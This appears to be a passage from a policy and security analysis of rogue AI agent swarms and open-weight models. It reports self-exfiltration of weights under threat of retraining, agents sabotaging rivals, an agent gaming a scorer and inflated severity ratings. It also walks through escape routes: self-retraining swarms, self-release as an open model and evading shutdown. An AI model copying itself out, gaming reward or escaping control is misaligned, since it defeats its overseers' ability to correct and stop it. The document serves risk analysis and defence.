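This loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the swarm would run it for itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares the ways a model could produce a successor. Copying the weights exactly takes little compute, but the copies never change. Hintze also trained a new model on the output of a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. This takes billions of tokens and days of chip time, and the new model acquired only part of the original's knowledge. Hintze considers this method infeasible for large models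 for now. The loop uses the remaining option, which is to copy the weights and train the copy further. Hintze discusses this option but did not test it.

The loop takes a long time even for a large swarm. The number of days it needs to collect its attempts is

days = attempts ÷ (agents × attempts per agent per day).

If 1,000 agents each make 10 scored attempts a day, they need 100 days to make a million. On K3, 1,000 agents would occupy roughly 140 to 330 eight-chip machines and cost about $260,000 to $610,000 a day, or $26 million to $61 million for the million attempts. With a smaller model such as Qwen3.6-27B, running one agent per chip at $1 to $2 per chip-hour, the same attempts would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million, but they would improve a weaker model. A narrow skill might take far fewer attempts. This swarm would need eight days to make the 80,000 attempts in the example from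 *What post-training adds to an open-weight model*.

Open models can become outdated within a hundred days. Between June and early November 2026, Chinese developers announced GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A swarm that spent those months training its own successor might finish with a model worse than the latest open one. It would probably gain more general ability by switching to each new open model as it appeared. Its own training would be more useful for skills that developers hold back, such as the hacking skills Moonshot tried to limit in K3.1 Pro.

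Inaccurate scoring could also ruin the loop. Suppose that 1% of a million attempts really succeed and that the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of the failures. The successor then learns from 10,000 real successes and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half of what it imitates is failure or cheating. Even the best-equipped developers have this problem. Axios reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods. One agent that had to recreate a program copied the answer from the original and received full credit. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face was also trying to fool a scorer. A swarm that scored its own attempts would have the same incentive, and nobody would be checking its scores.

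Hintze saw a different failure in tiny models that reproduce by training their offspring from scratch. In one experiment, selection favoured a version that needed almost no resources to run but could not reproduce, and the population died out.

Training also needs better hardware than running the model, including very fast links between chips. Machines in different places, which a swarm might rent or hijack one at a time, have much slower connections. After training, the swarm would have to send the successor to every machine. Sending a copy of K3 at one gigabit a second takes about three and a half hours. If training changed only a small part of the model, the swarm could send just that part.

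A K3 agent would need to earn $260 to $600 a day to pay for the chips it runs on before the swarm could save any money for training.

Coordination worked at Hugging Face partly because the agents all had the same goal. In another Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, agents sharing one set of code had slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. They tried to shut each other down and sometimes escalated to sabotage. A swarm that retrained itself might have similar conflicts if successive generations had different goals, though nobody has tested this.

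OpenAI could switch its swarm off because the agents ran on its own computers, but it had to recognise the problem first. On 27 June its staff had investigated a warning about the message board and decided to let the test continue. A swarm spread over many hosts would have no single off switch. But training a large model would require many connected chips in one place for days, so the training run would be the easiest part of the operation to find and stop.

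The evidence for the different steps is very uneven:

| Step | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents organise themselves without instructions | Observed at Hugging Face |
| An agent breaks into a machine and installs an open model | Observed in tests, on easy targets and under instruction |
| The new copy does the same to another machine | Observed in tests, twice in a row |
| Agents find and pay for their own hardware | Observed only in simplified tests of separate skills |
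| An agent post-trains another, much smaller model | Observed in tests |
| A swarm trains a better version of its own model and switches to it | Conjecture |
| An agent chooses an open model as a way of escaping control | Conjecture |
| A swarm survives for months while people try to shut it down | Conjecture |

### Why an agent might still take its own weights

An agent that handed its work to an open model would be relying on a less capable model. If the agent ran on an unreleased closed model, the open model might be eight months or more behind, and would probably be weakest at the long operations the agent would need it for.

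The successor might also not share the agent's goals. Other people trained the open model for their own purposes, and instructions alone may not override that training. In a test that asked Qwen3.5-122B to copy itself to another machine, it refused 62% of the time. Fine-tuning can easily remove refusals, but giving a model a lasting goal is harder, and the agent would have no reliable way to check the result. AI companies have the same difficulty with their own models, even with far more staff and computing power. An exact copy of the agent's weights would avoid the problem, or at least keep its goals as stable as they were before.

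There is some evidence that models will try to copy themselves when their training threatens their values. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given simulated opportunities to escape, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The experiment didn't offer an open model, so it doesn't show whether an agent would choose its own weights over one.

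The choice would depend on the odds of success as well as the goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 2% chance of copying out its own weights and a 50% chance of getting an open model running elsewhere. The open model is the better choice unless it is less than 4% as useful for the agent's purpose. It might be nearly as useful as the original for spreading a message, but an attack that no open model can carry out would require the agent's own weights.

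In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, guesses that a model like Claude Mythos might need 20 or 30 B300 chips, and says somebody would notice if it hijacked that much hardware. But people willingly spend millions of dollars on hosting a good new open model, so an escaping model could copy out its own weights and publish them as the work of an unknown company. Hosting firms would compete to run it, and their customers would pay for the chips. The original developer would probably recognise the model before long but could not recall the weights.

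Goedecke's scenario solves the hardware problem, but the weights still have to be stolen, which Goedecke thinks is probably the hardest part. The model would also have little control afterward. Its copies would not remember the escape, hosts and users would choose the copies' tasks, and anyone could retrain them. The model could influence events only through the tendencies already in its weights, and only while people kept choosing it over newer models. Reputable hosts would probably drop it once the developer proved where it came from, as they would any stolen model, though others might not. No known case resembles this scenario. The release would be hard to undo, and it would give the public access to the closed model, just as a leak by an activist would.

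### Whether stronger AI would outcompete a rogue swarm

Sceptics doubt that rogue swarms could compete economically, because a model's advantage depends on its ability relative to its rivals. A swarm running K3 would compete with companies that have lawful customers, long-term chip contracts, and K3 or a better model. If it sold programming work, its customers could buy the same model directly from Moonshot. Crime might pay better, but human criminals can run K3 too, and defenders can use stronger models to look for both swarms and criminals.

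This objection is a good reason to doubt that a swarm could grow large enough to rival the leading AI companies, because each extra agent adds to the traces the swarm leaves as well as to its income. It is a weaker reason to think that no swarm could survive. A hundred agents running a small model would cost perhaps $2,400 to $4,800 a day. If they worked in separate groups with different hosts and paid their bills on time, finding all of them might be very difficult.

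METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about agents inside AI companies. It examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that their agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice and remove non-public information about themselves, so the report may be more favorable to them than a fully independent one.

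The economic objection is strongest against a swarm built on an open model, because everyone else can use the same model. Only the developer could match the abilities of a swarm running an unreleased closed model, until the developer released it or open models caught up. In the months before that happened, the swarm might find flaws, or ways to earn money, that its competitors could not. Open models make it easier for a rogue swarm to get started, but stolen closed weights would give it a better chance of competing.

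## The time defenders have before open models catch up

The months before an open model matches a closed one are also useful to defenders. People who get early access to the closed model can find and fix weaknesses before everyone can download an equally capable model. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

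Toner points out that training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, but reaching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, rules to stop it spreading would have to become more invasive every year and would work less well. Toner would rather delay the spread a little and use the time to prepare. Better forecasts would also help, because preparation could start before any model had the ability.

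Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was an early test of how long defenders have. In April 2026 the security expert Alex Stamos told Platformer, in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 was in Mythos's class by September, so Stamos was roughly right.

### How much Project Glasswing repaired

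Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April was part of Project Glasswing, a programme to repair widely used software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month or so, the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

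Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, were much slower. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from a copy of its public dashboard that Coopersmith posted to a security mailing list (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
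|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports already sent. The true backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are wrong or duplicate others, and Anthropic may miss unannounced patches.

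Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already fixed. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Checking the reports is slow too. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. In October, Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

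The project's most persistent critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which is more detailed than its dashboard. That was only 15 more than in September. Over the same two months, the dashboard's total rose by 208 from the 421 reported in his earlier *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Repairs therefore probably hadn't stalled, although Anthropic hasn't explained why its two counts differ so much.

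Garrity's September analysis also found that Claude overstated how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. So the number of dangerous open-source flaws is probably well below Claude's estimates.

Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. Garrity had warned of this, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Some of those flaws may already have fixes, but if other researchers can find them independently, attackers can too.

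A patch protects people only once they install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure installation. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, so users are now also at risk between a patch's publication and its installation.

Companies that own their code and employ people to fix it can move much faster. Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Hospitals and water utilities are among the slowest. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that early access gives defenders more time, but that most such organisations can't use it. They would need tools built for their systems and engineers to install them, and software vendors have little commercial reason to provide either. The paper calls for governments to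 pay for this work, starting with essential services such as power and water.

### Why biological defences take longer

A software company can send a finished patch to millions of machines almost for free, while a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how long this takes. The Center for AI Safety argues in *AISN #78* that even if a model helped develop a vaccine, many people would die before it was ready.

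A six-month lag is far too short for this, but defenders can make some preparations without knowing which pathogen is coming. Toner, who isn't a biosecurity expert, gives the examples of screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. All of these could begin years before an open model can help with an attack, and Toner thought the warning signs were already clear enough to start.

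### How theft uses up the time

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out when a head start for defenders works. They must have their protection in place before attackers get an equivalent model by some other route, and before the public gets one. Suppose that protection takes 1/μ months on average, that a thief takes 1/λ months on average to get a copy, and that open models catch up after τ months. If both delays follow the exponential distribution that Commey uses, a defender is ready in time with probability

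μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With open models catching up after six months, the formula gives these chances:

| Average time to put protection in place | No theft | Theft after a year on average | Theft after three months on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 86% | 73% | 49% |
| 1 year | 39% | 32% | 18% |
| 3 years | 15% | 12% | 7% |

The first row is closest to well-run software companies, and the last is closest to vaccines. The last row is too optimistic because it assumes an exponential delay, which allows some very quick successes, while a vaccine that takes three years on average would almost never be ready in six months.

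The theft of an unreleased model can leave defenders with no head start. If a thief has a working copy two months after the developer finishes the model, and defenders get access at three months, the thief is a month ahead. If nobody notices the theft, defenders will keep to a schedule that assumes they have half a year. They may spend the usual 90 days on private disclosure when they should be making emergency repairs or disconnecting vulnerable systems. Detecting a theft and announcing it quickly is therefore valuable even when the developer can't get the weights back.

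### Hugging Face's use of an open model

Open models can also do defensive work directly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

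According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. AI agents went through a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attack data or credentials left the company's systems.

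The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control. It is weaker evidence that they need the newest one, because reading logs is easier than writing exploits, and GLM-5.2 was already months behind the best closed models at hacking. Developers of closed models can reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic does through its Cyber Verification Program, though that doesn't help a victim who hasn't enrolled. Hugging Face advised choosing and testing a private model before an attack, and said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

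That advice suits organisations with chips and skilled staff. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) says that open models are useful for drafting patches, filtering reports and studying private code, but that users still pay for computing, engineering and checking. A cheap model that raises many false alarms can cost more overall than a more expensive one.

### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

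Eight days after Hugging Face published its account, a group of technology companies released an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026) reports that it had 25 signers on the first day, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both mostly sell closed models.

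The signers accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want defenders to have models as good as the attackers', and they argue that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. They also think relying on a few closed models is risky, because those models can fail or be breached in ways outsiders can't detect.

Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control, but did not agree that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle the question with evidence.

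Project Glasswing gives some of that evidence, and it weakens the signers' claim about finding and fixing flaws. Defenders now find flaws faster than they can fix them. More people searching open-source code will add to the backlog unless they also help with repairs, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Broad access probably helps companies that can repair their own software and endangers organisations that can't, at least until repairs speed up.

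Amodei's tests would have limits too. They would measure what a model can do, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on how quickly people install patches or distribute vaccines.

Commey's model helps explain why both sides can sound right. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get an equivalent. Small-time criminals usually don't, so publication gives them almost all of the new ability. A state may be able to steal the weights or distil the model, while a hospital can do neither, so withholding can leave the hospital further behind the state. The argument for keeping a model closed is weaker if its developer can't protect the weights.

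Commercial interests also affect the debate. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models, and that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind.

### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that open weights will be sustainable in the long run but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. The argument runs roughly as follows:

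1. Closed models are about six months ahead, so they give some warning of what open models will soon do.
2. Governments resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly after a small one.
3. Misuse of open models will probably cause a small disaster before a very large one.
4. So campaigners should wait for that moment, and save their effort for dangers that would give no such warning, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI.

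Alexander supports step 3 by arguing that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. An early attack might then kill two people instead of one, and governments would act. Alexander admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no attempt between those two points.

A larger problem is that a ban comes too late for weights people have already downloaded. By the time of the first small disaster, the strongest model in circulation may be much more capable than the one that caused it. For similar reasons, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. Defenders also lose the six months' warning in step 1 if someone steals a model the public doesn't know about.

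Waiting is easier to justify for hacking than for biology. Criminals attack computers every day, so a rise in harm would show up quickly, and victims can usually recover.

### Securing weights or regulating release

If an open model will match a stolen one within months, protecting the weights buys only those months. A rough value for a security measure is

V = Δp × h × W,

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of theft, h is the extra harm per month from a stolen copy, and W is the number of months before open models catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10% and that a stolen copy would do $500 million of extra harm a month. The measure is worth $700 million if the window is seven months and $200 million if it is two.

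Shorter lags therefore justify spending less to protect any one model. But a leading developer finishes new models every few months, so the same security protects a series of them.

Faster repairs also make weight security more valuable. In the table above, preventing a theft that would otherwise come after three months on average raises the chance of being ready from 49% to 86% for defenders who need three months, but only from 18% to 39% for those who need a year. Funding maintainers and hospital engineers would therefore increase the return on money spent guarding weights.

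The main proposals delay different people:

| Measure | Whom it delays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight security | Thieves | Does nothing about open releases or distillation |
| Testing before release | Everyone, if a model fails | Needs the cooperation of foreign developers |
| Staged release | The public, while chosen defenders prepare | Wastes the time if repairs are slow |

IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies work with government AI testers on shared guidelines for protecting weights, and try the guidelines out in a government facility. This could help developers reach a level of protection against state attackers that none of them now claims to have.

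Testing matters most for open weights because a developer can't withdraw them afterwards. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which developers publish a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. But a government can't easily impose this abroad. The Center for AI Safety reports in *AISN #76* that the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 until 30 June 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 while that restriction was in force. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because they endanger it too.

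Anthropic's releases show how staged release can work for a closed model. After the limited release of Mythos Preview and the filtered public release of Fable 5, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 in August, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions.

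Developers of open models can stage a release too, by letting defenders use the model for a while before publishing the weights. The short gap between Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 and its release of the weights gave government testers time to report on the model's hacking ability. A gap of several months would be more useful, but competitors might publish first. Ee and Kraprayoon note that restricted access also delays the benefits of new models, makes developers' claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

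Both kinds of delay depend on keeping the weights secure. During a staged release, a thief can take the model while the chosen defenders are still making repairs. A model that a developer withholds after it fails a safety test may be the most valuable one to steal.
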